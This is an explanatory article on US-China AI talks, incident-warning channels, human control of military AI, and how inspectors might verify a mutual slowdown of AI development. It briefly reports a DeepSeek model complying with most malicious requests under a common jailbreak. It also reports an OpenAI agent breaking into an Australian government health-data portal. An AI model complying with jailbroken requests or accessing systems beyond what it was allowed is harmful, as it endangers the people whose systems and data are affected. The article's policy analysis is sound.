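Chinese labs show few signs that they would slow down for safety on their own. Anthropic's paper notes that as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has an interest in making its competitors look careless, but it also says that a growing number of people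 in China's labs and policy circles worry about safety.

American advances evidently stir the same fear of falling behind in China that DeepSeek stirred in Washington. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while its rival had suddenly set up "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for safety, but that delayed only the release of the weights.

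### The talks so far

China and the United States count different meetings as the first of their AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first dialogue took place in September during trade consultations in the United States. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. Later that month Xi visited the White House, which then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that this dialogue would meet by November. The American side called that meeting the first.

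Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups other than governments. He adds in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They have also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

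Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. He gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Australia has already reported a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health data.

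In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Bessent made the agreement public on CNBC the next day. No written statement from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

*United Daily News* reports that the governments confirmed another round of AI talks for 27 November, and AsiaOne expects Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. None of the topics officials have described would limit how fast either country develops AI. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

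### What a verified agreement would change

If both countries worked at half speed, the American lead wouldn't shrink, so the slowdown could go on for years, as Lifland thinks it must. The United States would still want some lead in case China secretly carried on at full speed, but it would need only enough to cover the time it took to discover the cheating and respond.

The table shows how many months of lead the United States would lose before returning to full speed. It assumes that American labs need two months to speed up again after the discovery, and that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress.

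| Time to discover cheating | Both had agreed to three-quarters speed | Both had agreed to half speed | Both had agreed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |

A lead of 6.5 months would therefore be enough for an agreement to slow to half speed if inspectors could discover cheating within 11 months. For a complete stop, they would have to discover it within 4.5 months. They would have to discover it even sooner if the cheating country could accelerate by automating its research.

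Inspectors could probably find large data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from satellites or grid operators. But a thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary warehouse, where researchers could use them for small experiments that lead to better training methods. Even at a large site, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were serving customers or training a new model.

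American chip controls make it harder to count China's chips. China would have to declare all of them, including any smuggled ones, and that could expose the smugglers and the labs to punishment. An amnesty for chips already in China might solve this, but it would reward the labs that broke the rules.

The Shenzhen agreement is even harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that both must still decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still technically involved, and no foreign inspector would be there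 to see how quickly the officer approved them.

The United States would have to accept inspections as well. American labs guard their methods closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Under an agreement with China, inspectors would need to see enough to assure Beijing that the labs had slowed down, without giving China the methods that keep them ahead.
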